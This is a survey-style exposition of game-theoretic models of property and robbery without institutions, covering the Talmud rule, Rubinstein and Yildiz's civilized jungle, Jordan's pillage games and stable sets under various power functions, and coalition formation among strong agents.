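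Suppose Ada claims all of 100 units and Ben claims 40 of them. Nobody disputes Ada's right to the other 60. A duel would give each an even chance of winning the disputed 40, so on average Ada can expect 80 units and Ben 20. Both would rather agree on that division and save the effort of a duel. If Ada offers Ben less than 20, he can safely refuse, because he knows a duel wouldn't be worth it to her.

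This method is called the Talmud rule, after a bankruptcy problem in the Talmud that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed in 1985. With more than two agents, every pair must divide its combined share in the same way. If three agents claim 100, 200 and 300 from a stock of 200, they get 50, 75 and 75. The first two have 125 between them. The second gets the 25 that the first doesn't claim, and they split the other 100 equally.

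Schwarz proves that repeated challenges between pairs lead to the Talmud division in a finite number of rounds. This division is inefficient, but it can serve as the starting endowments for a market. Nobody wants to return to fighting after trading, because fighting would bring them at most their Talmud share, and trade leaves them at least as well off. Schwarz concludes that a market economy could grow out of anarchy without a social contract or a regulator.

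Every claimant gets something under the Talmud rule, however small the claim. This doesn't show that weak agents would get anything, because the model describes how equally strong agents would settle unequal claims. Houba and Luttens keep the difference in strength in their random version, where the weaker agent may by chance keep its goods but can never take any of the stronger agent's.

### When a claim needs a reason

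In the "civilized jungle" of Rubinstein and Yıldız, an agent needs both greater strength and a reason that the society accepts to take someone's house. The society's shared "language" is a list of criteria that rank the agents, such as wealth or education. To justify a claim to a house, an agent must rank first on at least one criterion among the occupant and everyone who would rather live there than where they are. In a civilized equilibrium, the occupant of each house can justify living there and is stronger than anyone else who could justify living there.

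How much this restrains the strong depends on the language. If there is only one criterion and it ranks the agents without ties, they effectively choose houses in that order. Strength is then irrelevant, and the weakest agent could choose first. If the society instead accepts reasons like "my name is Ada", everyone has a reason for every house, so strength decides and the weakest agent chooses last. The same happens if strength itself is an accepted criterion. Rubinstein and Yıldız take the language as given, so they don't consider whether the strong might choose the criteria.

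With several criteria, the equilibrium may be inefficient. In one of their examples, there are four agents and four houses, and the language has two criteria, here called wealth and education:

| Agent, strongest first | Houses, best first | Rank by wealth | Rank by education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | *a, b, c, d* | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | *b, a, c, d* | 1 | 4 |
| Cleo | *a, c, b, d* | 4 | 1 |
| Dan | *a, d, b, c* | 2 | 3 |

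In an ordinary jungle, Ada would live in *a*, Ben in *b*, Cleo in *c* and Dan in *d*. In the civilized jungle, Ada can't justify living in *a*, because Dan, who is richer than her, and Cleo, who is better educated, also want it.

The only equilibrium puts Ben in *a* and Ada in *b*. Ben can justify *a* because he is the richest of the four. Cleo could justify it by her education, but Ben is stronger. Ben would rather have *b*, but Ada is better educated than he is, and nobody else wants that house. She is also stronger, so she stays. Ada and Ben would both like to swap, which would hurt nobody, but Ada still could not justify living in *a*. Dan, the weakest, lives in *d* with or without the rules, so here the need for reasons leaves the two strongest agents worse off without helping him.

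There may also be no equilibrium. In another example, Ada is the strongest of three agents but comes second on both criteria, behind Ben on wealth and Cleo on education. Ada and Ben both like house *a* best, while Cleo likes *b* best and then *a*. If Ben lives in *a* and Cleo in *b*, Ada can evict Ben by pointing to her education. Ben can then evict Cleo from *b* by pointing to his wealth. This leaves Cleo in *c*, so she now wants *a* too. Ada is neither the richest nor the best educated of the three, so she can no longer justify staying in *a*.

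These problems don't arise if every agent outranks everyone weaker on at least one criterion. The ordinary jungle outcome is then also a civilized equilibrium, whatever the agents' tastes. Rubinstein and Yıldız show that this condition is close to necessary if the criteria have no ties. With some exceptions, when the condition fails, there are tastes for which no civilized equilibrium is efficient. They call the condition intuitive but not necessarily realistic.

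## How can property last in a pillage game?

In Jordan's pillage game, property lasts only if the agents who would lose from a robbery are at least as strong as those who would gain from it. Every agent always wants more wealth, so a weak agent can't rely on the strong not wanting what it has, as it can in Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle.

### The rules

In Jordan's model, n agents divide one unit of wealth. An allocation w gives agent i an amount wᵢ. No amount is negative, and together they add up to 1. A power function π gives a number π(C, w) for the power of each coalition C at each allocation w. It can take many forms, but it must satisfy three axioms, which Saxton (2018), in *Strictly monotonic multidimensional sequences and stable sets in pillage games*, puts in roughly these words:

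1. A coalition that gains members doesn't become weaker.
2. A coalition doesn't become weaker if some members get richer and none gets poorer.
3. A coalition becomes strictly stronger if every member gets richer.

Rowat and Kerber show that a coalition's power can depend only on its own members' wealth. If its members hold the same amounts in two allocations, the second axiom implies that the coalition is at least as strong in each as in the other, so it is equally strong in both.

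*A Ramsey Bound on Stable Sets in Jordan Pillage Games* (Kerber and Rowat, 2011) proves with examples that none of the three axioms follows from the other two. If a coalition is only as strong as its poorest member, adding a poorer member weakens it, which violates only the first axiom. If all coalitions are equally strong whatever they hold, only the third axiom fails. Kerber and Rowat liken this case to strong property rights, since nobody can overpower anybody else. The third axiom therefore excludes a society in which property is secure from the start.

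If W stands for the agents who would be richer at w′ and L for those who would be poorer, then w′ dominates w when

π(W, w) > π(L, w).

The inequality is strict, so an evenly matched attack fails.

The victims of a successful raid can't take back their wealth without new allies. The raiders were already stronger, and the raid made them richer and the victims poorer.

### Why a coalition has no fixed worth

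Cooperative game theory usually describes a game by its characteristic function, which gives each coalition a single number for what its members can secure together. In the three-player majority game, for example, any two players can secure the whole unit, so every pair is worth 1.

In a pillage game where the richer side wins, the amount Ada can secure on her own depends on how wealth is already divided. If she has 0.6 and Ben and Cleo have 0.2 each, she can take their shares and secure the full 1. If she has 0.4 and they have 0.3 each, they can join together and take everything from her, so she can secure nothing.

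Some theorists use a more general description, the partition function, which lets a coalition's worth depend on how the outsiders are grouped. It still can't distinguish the two cases, because Ada faces the same pair of outsiders in both and only the holdings differ.

MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat (2015), in *Pillage games with multiple stable sets*, give a business example of wealth that also carries power. Google wanted to defend the makers of Android phones against Apple's lawsuits, so it sold patents to HTC. Days later, HTC used them to sue Apple. A model with fixed worths can represent the patents' value to HTC, but it can't also represent how they made HTC a stronger ally.

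### When wealth is power

Jordan's leading example uses the simplest power function that satisfies the axioms. A coalition's power is its members' total wealth:

π(C, w) = the sum of wᵢ over all i in C.

The core of this game contains only two kinds of allocation. Either one agent has everything, or two agents have half each. Jung gives a short proof:

- If an agent has something but less than half, all the others together have more than half. They can rob that agent and share the proceeds.
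- If an agent has more than half but not everything, that agent can rob all the others.
- If every holding is 0, ½ or 1, anyone with something to steal has at least half. The others have at most half between them, so they can't take it.

With three agents, the core has six allocations. One agent holds everything in three of them, and two agents hold half each in the other three.

The stable set is larger than the core. Jordan proved that this game has exactly one stable set, and that it contains every dyadic allocation, meaning one in which each holding is zero or a power of one half (1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on). With three agents, the dyadic allocations are the six core allocations and the three orderings of (½, ¼, ¼). With four agents there are 35, including (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and (½, ¼, ⅛, ⅛).

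Internal stability follows from the doubling in this list. If the agents move from one dyadic allocation to another, each agent who gains ends up with at least twice their starting wealth, so the winners together gain at least as much as they started with. The losers can't lose more than they had. Total gains equal total losses, so the winners can't have started with more wealth than the losers, and the move fails.

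External stability is easy to check with three agents. Any allocation outside the nine fits one of these cases:

- One agent has more than half but not everything, and can take the rest.
- One agent has exactly half, and the other two have different amounts, both above zero. The richer of those two can rob the poorer and end up with half.
- Everyone has less than half. Any two agents then outweigh the third and can take half each.

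All three cases lead to an allocation in the set. Jordan's proof covers any number of agents.

Secondary accounts of this result differ slightly. Jung reproduces it as Theorem 3.3 of Jordan's 2006 paper, with the full dyadic set. In one passage, Rowat and Kerber list only equal divisions among one, two, four, eight or more agents, which would exclude (½, ¼, ¼). But their three-agent example includes that allocation, and Kerber and Rowat count nine members of the set, while the shorter list would give six. The shorter list can't be right, because no allocation on it dominates (½, ¼, ¼), so external stability would fail.

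### How two small holders stop a large one

Suppose Ada has ½, while Ben and Cleo have ¼ each. This allocation isn't in the core, because Ada is twice as strong as Ben and could rob him if Cleo stood aside.

1. Ada takes Ben's quarter, which leads to (¾, 0, ¼).
2. Ada is now three times as strong as Cleo and Ben has nothing, so she takes Cleo's quarter too.
3. Cleo can foresee this, so she sides with Ben before the first robbery.
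4. Ben and Cleo have ½ between them, which exactly matches Ada. An attack needs strictly greater power, so it fails.

Cleo doesn't need to care about Ben. She defends him because his wealth, while he has it, is what stops Ada from robbing her.

Ada might offer Cleo a share of the loot in return for her help. Suppose they agree on (0.7, 0, 0.3). Cleo would gain 0.05, but Ada would then have more than twice Cleo's wealth and could take all of it. The model has no way to enforce a promise that she won't. Cleo would be safe at (½, 0, ½), but Ada would gain nothing from the robbery. Any deal that makes Ada richer also leaves her able to take everything Cleo has.

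The remaining raids fail for simpler reasons. Ben and Cleo can't rob Ada together, because their combined power only equals hers. They can't rob each other either.

An equal division among the three, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), doesn't last. Ada and Ben together have ⅔ against Cleo's ⅓, so they can take her share and move to (½, ½, 0). Each is then strong enough to hold off the other, and Cleo has no wealth to add to either side. Since neither Ada nor Ben has reason to fear being robbed next, nothing deters them from robbing Cleo. They have to split the loot equally, because otherwise the richer of the two could rob the other.

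Four equal holdings last. If Ada and Ben try to rob Cleo and Dan and end with half each, both sides hold ½, so the attack fails. If Ada, Ben and Cleo rob Dan together, they reach (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0), and two of them will then rob the third. If everyone expects Cleo to be the third, she sides with Dan at the start, and the attack fails because both sides again hold ½.

Equality alone doesn't protect anyone. Two of three equal agents can rob the third and then stop safely. With four equal agents, however, any group strong enough to start robbing includes someone who would end up losing.

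### The core for agents who look ahead

Jordan made this reasoning precise with what he called an expectation. *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability* (Dutta and Vohra, 2016) describes it as a function f that takes each allocation to the final outcome the agents expect from it. If they expect an allocation to last, f maps it to itself. Final outcomes last, so f(f(w)) = f(w) for every allocation w. All agents share one expectation.

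If a raid would lead from w to w′, agents who look ahead compare their present wealth with what they would have at f(w′), where the raid will ultimately end. Those who would end up richer support the raid, those who would end up poorer oppose it, and the side with more power at w wins.

For example, a raid from (½, ¼, ¼) to (¾, 0, ¼) leaves Cleo's wealth unchanged at first. But the expected final outcome is (1, 0, 0), so she opposes the raid from the start.

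An expectation is consistent if the agents expect a raid only when it would succeed on this test, and expect an allocation to last only when no raid from it would succeed. The farsighted core is the set of allocations from which no raid would succeed under a given consistent expectation.

Jordan proved that a set of allocations is stable exactly when it is the farsighted core under some consistent expectation.

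Suppose the agents expect every allocation in a stable set S to last, and every allocation outside S to lead to one in S that dominates it. External stability guarantees that such an allocation exists. Any raid from an allocation in S must then end at an allocation in S. Internal stability means that no allocation in S dominates another, so the raid's supporters aren't strong enough to succeed.

A farsighted core meets both conditions for a stable set. First, none of its allocations dominates another. If one did, agents could move straight from the dominated allocation to the dominating one and expect to stay there, so the dominated allocation wouldn't be in the farsighted core. Second, from any allocation outside the farsighted core, the expected outcome is an allocation in the core that dominates the starting one.

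This theorem answers a natural objection to stable sets, that some of the allocations in them are open to profitable raids. These raids benefit only agents who don't look past the first step.

More than one expectation may be consistent. From (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), for instance, the agents might expect any of the three pairs to rob the third agent. Jung shows that when wealth is power, every consistent expectation produces the same farsighted core, the dyadic set.

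Jung extends the game by placing agents in separate regions. Raiders can gather in one region and rob people there, but they can't rob people in two regions at once. Without foresight, this limit changes the stable set a great deal. Suppose Ada has 0.8, while Ben and Cleo have 0.1 each and live in different regions. With these three agents, Jung finds a stable set that contains this allocation, although Ada could easily rob one and then the other. With four agents and two regions, there is no stable set. But if the agents look ahead, the allocations that last are again exactly the dyadic ones, wherever the agents live.

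### Why stable sets are finite

Jordan proved that every stable set in every pillage game contains only finitely many allocations. The argument uses the third axiom.

A stable set can't contain four allocations in a row where Ada gets richer at each step, Cleo gets poorer and Ben stays the same. If it did, Ada couldn't be stronger than Cleo at the second allocation, or she could force a move to the third. Cleo couldn't be stronger than Ada either, or she could force a move back to the first. They would have to be equally strong at the second allocation and, by the same reasoning, at the third. But Ada gets richer and therefore stronger between the two, while Cleo gets poorer and weaker, so they can't be equally strong at both.

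The same argument applies to any group of winners and any group of losers. A fixed number of agents can be divided into winners, losers and bystanders in only finitely many ways, so a large enough set of allocations must contain four in such a row, which a stable set can't contain.

Kerber and Rowat worked out what "large enough" means using Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure. For two agents, their bound is three allocations, and the wealth-is-power game reaches it with (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). For three agents, the bound is much looser, and mathematicians know only that it lies between about 16,000 and 19 million.

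Saxton reduced the upper bound on the number of stable allocations for three agents to 27. Rowat and Kerber reduced it to 15 and showed that some games reach it, but they needed further assumptions, including that agents differ only in their wealth. When wealth is power, three agents have nine stable allocations. Saxton's general bound for n agents is 3 raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1, which is more than 14 million for four agents, while the wealth-is-power game with four agents has 35 stable allocations.

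The stable set's finiteness matters more than its exact size, because a gap separates each stable allocation from the others. Agents therefore can't adjust their holdings gradually and stay within the set. Any small enough gift or tax produces an allocation outside it.

These results don't show that every pillage game has a stable set, or that a game can have only one. MacKenzie and colleagues construct a four-agent game with two stable sets, although its power function makes one agent much stronger than the rest regardless of wealth.

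### When wealth votes

*Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan, 2001) studies a similar game in which agents have votes in proportion to their wealth. A coalition with more than half of the wealth can take everything. The core is the same as when wealth is power, but the stable set is different. It contains every allocation in which one agent has half, however the others divide the rest, and every equal division among a number of agents that is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on).

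The two games differ in how they treat bystanders. Suppose Ada has 0.5, Ben 0.3 and Cleo 0.2. In the pillage game, Ada stays neutral because she has 0.5 whether or not Ben robs Cleo. Ben therefore only has to be stronger than Cleo, so he takes her 0.2 and ends up with 0.5.

In the voting game, Ben needs Ada's votes to rob Cleo because his 0.3 isn't a majority. Ada would help only if she got some of Cleo's wealth, but she would then have more than half and could take everything from Ben as well. Ben therefore won't propose the robbery, and Cleo keeps her 0.2.

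Cleo could keep 0.1 or 0.01 for the same reason. With three or more agents, this stable set is infinite. It contains long sequences of allocations in which Ben gets steadily richer and Cleo steadily poorer. A stable set of a pillage game cannot contain such sequences. The argument for finiteness fails here because Ben's advantage over Cleo no longer lets him rob her.

However, voting doesn't protect every dyadic allocation. If five agents hold (¼, ¼, ¼, ⅛, ⅛), the first, second and fourth have ⅝ of the votes and can move to (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0.2, 0), which is stable in the voting game. They are strong enough to make the same move in the pillage game, but there the second agent would then rob the fourth. The fourth foresees this and refuses to join.

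Ben needs a majority in the voting game only because the rules require it. A society that can enforce such a rule already has an institution, and the pillage game models a society without institutions.

### How much depends on exact ties

At (½, ¼, ¼), Ben and Cleo have exactly enough to stop Ada. A shift of about one hundredth is enough to cost somebody everything:

| Ada, Ben, Cleo | Who can rob whom | Where it ends |
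|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | No raid succeeds if agents look ahead | It lasts |
| 0.51, 0.245, 0.245 | Ada outweighs Ben and Cleo together | Ada has everything |
| 0.49, 0.255, 0.255 | Any two outweigh the third | Two have half each |
| 0.50, 0.26, 0.24 | Ben outweighs Cleo, and Ada stays out | Ada and Ben have half each |

In the third row, Ada is slightly poorer and the other two are slightly richer, but the person who loses everything may still be Ben or Cleo.

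The rule for ties matters just as much. The model assumes that an evenly matched attack fails. If attackers won ties, then even when two agents held half the wealth each, either could take the other's share.

Agents in the model have a reason to create exact ties, which would be very unlikely if holdings came about by chance. When Ada and Ben rob Cleo, they choose to hold half each because any other division would leave one of them exposed to robbery.

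A robber may also stop before taking everything. Suppose Ada has 0.4, Ben 0.25 and Cleo 0.35. Ada can take 0.1 from Cleo and stop at (½, ¼, ¼). Ben stays out because his wealth doesn't change. If Ada tried to take all of Cleo's wealth, Ben would be next, so he would side with Cleo, and together they would outweigh Ada by 0.6 to 0.4. The possible alliance between Ben and Cleo limits how much Ada takes. But the theory doesn't predict that she will do this. She and Ben could instead take everything from Cleo and have half each, which is just as good for Ada and better for Ben.

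The model therefore explains why people might settle on an exact division, but not how they would keep to it. Harvests fail and buildings burn down, and every small loss would set off a new round of robbery. Agents would also need to know one another's wealth exactly. In his later work on pillage games with production, Jordan called the balance of power "typically too delicate to support all efficient allocations". He showed that the legitimate set, an extension of the stable set, can support all efficient allocations for a large class of power functions.

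### How much depends on shared expectations

Four equal holdings last only if the agents agree about what would happen after a robbery. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo consider robbing Dan. They all know that two of them will then rob the third, but each expects to be one of the two. All three join, and they outweigh Dan by ¾ to ¼. One of them is wrong, but by the time that agent finds out, Dan has no wealth left to help with the defence.

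Dutta and Vohra show that this problem also affects other theories of foresight. In one of their examples, two agents each have a secure position that they could give up in the hope that a third agent will then favour them, but the third can favour only one. Yet a standard definition of farsighted stability treats both positions as unstable, because it lets each of the two expect to be the one favoured. Jordan rules this out by assuming that the agents share a single expectation, but he doesn't explain how they come to share it.

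His definition also lets Cleo defend Ben before anyone attacks her own wealth. Jung notes that some other theories focus on the attackers' foresight. In those theories, Ada may take Ben's wealth, moving from (½, ¼, ¼) to (¾, 0, ¼), and then take Cleo's to reach (1, 0, 0). Jung objects that the victims can look ahead too, so Cleo would help Ben at once.

Jung is right about what Cleo would want to do, but the model leaves out timing, which determines whether she could do it. If Ada can take Ben's quarter before Cleo reaches him, Cleo has to face Ada alone, with ¼ against Ada's ¾. With three agents, only the six core allocations would then last, and in each of them at least one agent has nothing.

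## How does the answer change with the source of power?

When wealth is the only source of power, Ben and Cleo can each hold a quarter against Ada's half. Most other power functions upset this balance. For example, if every agent also adds a little strength of its own, the game may have no stable set.

The table compares power functions for three agents who differ only in their wealth. The results come from Rowat and Kerber, except for the shares in the last row, which are calculated from their formula for one value of v. The number of agents in a coalition is m, the sums and the maximum are taken over its members, and each allocation listed stands for every reordering of its shares among the agents.

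| Source of power | Power of a coalition | Stable set for three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Σ wᵢ | (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0), (½, ¼, ¼) |
| Wealth and numbers, v between 0 and 1 | Σ (wᵢ + v) | None exists |
| Wealth and numbers, v = 1 | Σ (wᵢ + v) | (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) |
| Wealth and numbers, v above 1 | Σ (wᵢ + v) | (½, ½, 0) |
| Cobb–Douglas, α between 0 and 1 | m^α × (Σ wᵢ)^(1−α) | None exists |
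| The richest member | max wᵢ | (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
| Square roots of wealth | Σ √wᵢ | (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0), (⅔, ⅙, ⅙) |
| Square roots and numbers, v = 0.1 | Σ (√wᵢ + v) | (1, 0, 0), about (0.72, 0.14, 0.14) and (0.43, 0.43, 0.14) |

### Why a little strength in numbers upsets the balance

Jordan calls the function Σ (wᵢ + v) "strength in numbers" because each member adds a fixed amount v to a coalition's power. Suppose v is 0.1 and Ada, Ben and Cleo hold 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Ada's power is then 0.65, which equals the power of Ben and Cleo together.

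1. Ben is stronger than Cleo, so he can rob her. If he takes everything, they reach (0.55, 0.45, 0).
2. Cleo now has nothing to lose, so she stays out of the next fight. Ada's power of 0.65 beats Ben's 0.55, and she takes all he has.
3. Ben therefore needs to leave Cleo something to defend. A hundredth would be enough, but so would a thousandth, and there is no smallest amount.

A stable set would have to contain the allocation that leaves Cleo the least while still giving her a reason to fight. No such allocation exists, so there is no stable set.

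This problem doesn't arise when wealth is the only source of power, because Ben gains all of Cleo's power when he takes her wealth and can then face Ada on his own. Under strength in numbers, he loses the 0.1 that Cleo herself added to the defence.

The Cobb–Douglas function, named after a standard formula for production, fails for the same reason. An agent without wealth has no power alone but makes a wealthy partner stronger. If α is ½, Ada with ⅔ of the wealth is exactly as powerful as Ben and Cleo with ⅓ between them. If Ben takes Cleo's share, he has to face Ada alone, with half as much wealth as she has.

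Jordan's theorem about farsighted agents shows that any consistent expectation about where raids will end would produce a stable set. If a game has no stable set, the agents therefore can't share such an expectation. The theory then makes no prediction, not even that robbery will continue forever.

A stable set exists again when a coalition's size adds more to its power. If v is 1, an agent who owns everything has a power of 2 and can just hold off two agents who own nothing. If v is above 1, those two can rob the owner, so the core is empty and the stable set consists of the three allocations in which two agents own half each. Rowat and Kerber prove that these allocations form the only stable set in every three-agent game with an empty core, provided that the agents differ only in wealth.

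### When size comes first

When v is above 1, one extra member outweighs all the wealth in the game. This is the majority pillage game, in which the larger side wins and wealth only breaks ties. Jordan and Obadia (2015), in *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, point out that the raiders only have to outnumber the agents they rob, not make up a majority of the whole society.

The tie-breaking rule greatly affects which divisions are stable. In the classic majority game, which has no such rule, MacKenzie and colleagues describe infinitely many stable sets. In one of them, Cleo always has 0.1, while Ada and Ben divide the other 0.9 in any way. Neither can take from the other, because one against one is a tie. If the richer agent wins ties, most of these divisions allow robbery, and only the half-and-half splits remain stable.

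For larger groups, Jordan and Obadia look for symmetric stable sets. If such a set contains an allocation, it also contains every allocation made by swapping shares among the agents. With an odd number of agents, there is exactly one symmetric stable set. In each of its allocations, the smallest possible majority shares everything equally, so three agents out of five would hold a third each.

No symmetric stable set exists when the number of agents is even and at least four. Suppose we try, with four agents, the set of all equal splits among three of them. The allocation (½, ½, 0, 0) is outside this set, so for the set to be stable, some three-way split would have to dominate it. But Ada and Ben would both lose from any three-way split, and Cleo and Dan can't force one on them because the sides are equal in number and Ada and Ben have all the wealth.

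Adding (½, ½, 0, 0) to the set doesn't help, because that allocation dominates (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0). Ada and Ben would both gain from the change, and they outnumber Cleo, who would lose. Jordan and Obadia prove that every other symmetric candidate also fails, but their proof doesn't rule out a stable set that treats the agents unequally.

### When an ally or an extra coin adds less

Strength in numbers makes allies more valuable. Under the "champion" function, they may be worth nothing, because a coalition is only as strong as its richest member. If three agents each hold a third of the wealth, they are all safe, because any two together are no stronger than the other. This allocation is in the core, so it lasts even if nobody looks ahead. But if Ada's share rises to 0.34 and the others' shares fall to 0.33 each, she can rob them both.

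Under the square-root function, each extra unit of wealth adds less power than the one before. Two people with small fortunes are therefore more powerful together than one person with the same total wealth. Ben and Cleo need only a sixth of the wealth each to match Ada's two thirds, since 2√⅙ and √⅔ are both about 0.82.

A stable set can also exist when power depends on the square root of wealth and each member adds a little power to a coalition. Suppose v is again 0.1, and Ben has taken enough from Cleo to reach (0.69, 0.25, 0.06). Ada and Cleo would both gain by moving to about (0.72, 0.14, 0.14), and together they can force Ben to accept it. When power rises in proportion to wealth, Ada's share at the point of balance is the same however Ben and Cleo divide the rest, so she has no reason to help Cleo.

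### When some agents are stronger than others

In all the games above, two agents with the same wealth have the same power. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) drops this assumption by giving each agent i an intrinsic strength vᵢ, so a coalition's power is Σ (wᵢ + vᵢ).

With three agents, nobody can be sure of keeping anything in the core unless they are at least as powerful as the other two combined. This leaves few possibilities:

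- One agent can own everything if its strength plus 1 is at least the combined strength of the other two.
- Two agents can share everything if the third has no strength and the two sharers have equal power. Both must hold something, so their strengths must differ by less than 1.
- Three agents can't all hold something. If Ada matches Ben and Cleo together, and Ben matches Ada and Cleo together, then Cleo's power must be zero.

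The core can therefore contain at most three allocations with one owner and three with two owners, six in total. Kerber and colleagues show that only eight combinations can occur. In the table, Ada is at least as strong as Ben, who is at least as strong as Cleo.

| Allocations in the core | When a stable set exists |
|---|---|
| None | Ada's strength exceeds Cleo's by at most ½ |
| Ada owns everything | Ada's strength exceeds the other two's combined by more than 1 |
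| Ada or Ben owns everything | Cleo's strength is 0, Ben's is above 1 and Ada's is exactly 1 more than Ben's |
| Ada or Ben owns everything, or they share | Cleo's strength is 0, and three times Ben's is more than 1 plus Ada's |
| Any one agent owns everything | Ada's strength is 1 and the others' is 0, or all three have strength 1 |
| Any one agent owns everything, or Ada and Ben share | Ada and Ben have strength ½ and Cleo has 0 |
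| Any one agent owns everything, or Ada shares with either of the others | Ada's strength is at least ⅓ but below 1, and the others' is 0 |
| Any one agent owns everything, or any two share | Nobody has any intrinsic strength |

The stable set includes an allocation that leaves something to all three only in the last two rows. In both, Ben and Cleo have no strength apart from their wealth. If Ben took everything from Cleo, he would also gain all the power she had added to their defence, so he could still match Ada. If Cleo had strength of her own, Ben would lose that strength when he robbed her, which is the problem that left the strength-in-numbers game without a stable set.

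Suppose only Ada has intrinsic strength, equal to ½. The stable allocation in which everybody holds something is then (¼, ⅜, ⅜). Ada is the strongest of the three but has the least wealth, because the others need more wealth to balance her strength. The stable set also contains the allocation in which Ada owns everything, and the theory doesn't determine which of the two will occur.

If her strength is above 1, however, she takes everything. If it is between 0 and ⅓, no stable set exists. At a strength of 0.2, for example, Ada, Ben and Cleo might hold (0.05, 0.60, 0.35). Ben exactly matches Ada and Cleo together, but Cleo is stronger than Ada and can take some of her wealth. Cleo has to leave Ada something to defend, and again there is no smallest positive amount. Once Ada's strength reaches ⅓, Cleo is never stronger than Ada when Ben exactly matches the two of them together.

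When the core is empty, differences in strength have no effect on the stable shares until they become so large that no stable set exists. Suppose Ada and Ben have strength 2 and Cleo has 1.6. With half the wealth, Cleo has a power of 2.1 and can defend herself against Ada if Ada has no wealth. The usual half-and-half splits are therefore stable. If Cleo's strength were 1.4, Ada could rob her, and there would be no stable set.

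Kerber and colleagues hoped to find a version of the theory that economists could test on data. They concluded that stable sets too often fail to exist when power rises in proportion to wealth, and suggested that functions such as the square root may be better candidates.

### One powerful agent and three lesser ones

The three-agent games of Kerber and colleagues have at most one stable set. MacKenzie and colleagues built a four-agent game to show that some pillage games have more than one. In this game, Ada has an intrinsic strength of 10. Ben, Cleo and Dan normally have much less, say 1 each, so Ada can usually take everything they own.

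There are four exceptional allocations at which the three can defend themselves. If they all act together at one of these, each has a strength of 3 instead of 1. With all the wealth, their power is 3 × 3 + 1, which exactly matches Ada's 10. The allocations depend on a parameter, and one choice gives these shares:

| Allocation | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Who can force a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1/9 | 5/9 | 3/9 | Ben and Dan, to R |
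| Q | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | Ben and Cleo, to S |
| R | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 | Cleo and Dan, to Q |
| S | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | Cleo and Dan, to P |

Neither P nor Q dominates the other. A move from one to the other would set Cleo against Dan, and whichever of them stood to lose would be richer and could resist. The same is true of R and S. But P dominates S, S dominates Q, Q dominates R, and R dominates P.

This cycle produces two stable sets, and the power function gives no reason to prefer either. Both contain the allocation in which Ada owns everything. One also contains P and Q, and the other R and S. Ben therefore has a ninth in both exceptional allocations of one set and four ninths in both of the other.

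Adding groups of three lesser agents, each group with its own exceptional allocations, allows more stable sets. A game with n agents, one of them powerful, has 2^((n − 1)/3) stable sets, so there are four with seven agents and 1,024 with 31.

The construction proves that stable sets need not be unique, but it is very artificial, because MacKenzie and colleagues chose the exceptional allocations to create the cycle. They also describe a version in which the lesser agents' strength rises gradually as they approach one of these allocations, but the three can still match Ada only at that exact allocation.

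Several stable sets can arise more naturally when there are different kinds of goods. Suppose Ben and Cleo each hold one of two different bundles, and each is weaker when holding the bundle they prefer. Whoever has the less attractive bundle can force a swap, but the swap makes them the weaker one. Each of the two allocations therefore dominates the other, which can't happen with a single good. MacKenzie and colleagues use such a pair to build a game with only three agents and two stable sets.

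### When victims live apart

Distance can limit power even when wealth is its only source. In Jung's spatial game, Ben and Cleo could keep 0.1 each against Ada's 0.8 because she can't raid two regions at once. His stable set for three agents contains the dyadic allocations and every allocation in which one agent has at least half the wealth and the other two have equal shares in different regions.

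Ada can rob Ben, but that leads to (0.9, 0, 0.1), which isn't in the stable set. She would need a second raid to get everything. The ordinary definition of dominance covers only one raid at a time, so no allocation in the set dominates the starting allocation.

Jung considers such allocations implausible because Ada will eventually rob both Ben and Cleo, and the allocations don't last in his farsighted version. Distance therefore protects Ben and Cleo only if Ada doesn't plan a second raid.

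### When wealth is also productive

Jordan's 2009 paper gives each agent a way to turn wealth into consumption goods. Leaving an agent with nothing may then waste its ability to produce. Kerber and colleagues expect this to favour allocations in which everyone holds something, but they are less sure that it would restore stable sets where none exist.

Efficient production may also require a shift in power, as in Jordan's example of landowners who block a land reform. Suppose power comes from land alone. Ada owns all the land and can grow one tonne of grain on it, while Ben could grow two. If she gave him the land, he could give her 1.5 tonnes of the harvest and both would gain. But he would then be stronger than her and could keep the whole harvest. Ada is safe only if she keeps more than half the land, so total output stays below 1.5 tonnes.

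An asset such as a factory may be impossible to divide in this way. Chaturvedi (2021), in *Stability and efficiency in a model of production and pillage*, asks who can hold such an asset if no law protects the owner. In the model, groups differ in how productive and how powerful they are. Chaturvedi finds that, for a wide class of cases, shared expectations are enough to keep the asset with an efficient owner.

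In one of his proofs, larger groups always produce more, so the efficient owner is the whole society. Group size also adds enough power that the rest of society can overpower any single agent. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo jointly own a factory that produces 9 units, and each receives 3. Any two of them could produce 7 without the third.

1. Ada and Ben consider expelling Cleo and taking 3.5 each.
2. Ben and Cleo could then expel Ada, because two agents outweigh one.
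3. They could later let her back in to restore full production, but give her almost nothing. Ben might get 5 units and Cleo nearly 4.
4. If Ada fears this outcome, she won't help to expel Cleo in the first place.

Chaturvedi uses the consistent set, a solution that Michael Chwe proposed in 1994. A raid fails Chwe's test if it could lead to any stable outcome, however unlikely, that leaves a raider no better off. But Ada might reasonably decide that Ben would rather keep his 3.5 units than risk another fight, and join him in expelling Cleo.

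## Which coalition of strong agents holds together?

In a pillage game, Cleo defends Ben's wealth because Ada would rob her next. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model depends on the same fear, but its rules are simpler. Each agent has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. A coalition with more than half of the power present can permanently eliminate everyone else. Those who remain at the end divide a prize, such as the revenue of a state, in proportion to their power.

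These rules suit a military junta or a party leadership, where losers may be exiled or killed. Because nobody can make a binding promise, two agents who have just eliminated a third can turn on each other.

### Three agents with powers 3, 4 and 5

Suppose Ada has a power of 5, Ben has 4 and Cleo has 3. The total is 12, so eliminating anyone takes more than 6. No agent has that much alone, but any two do together.

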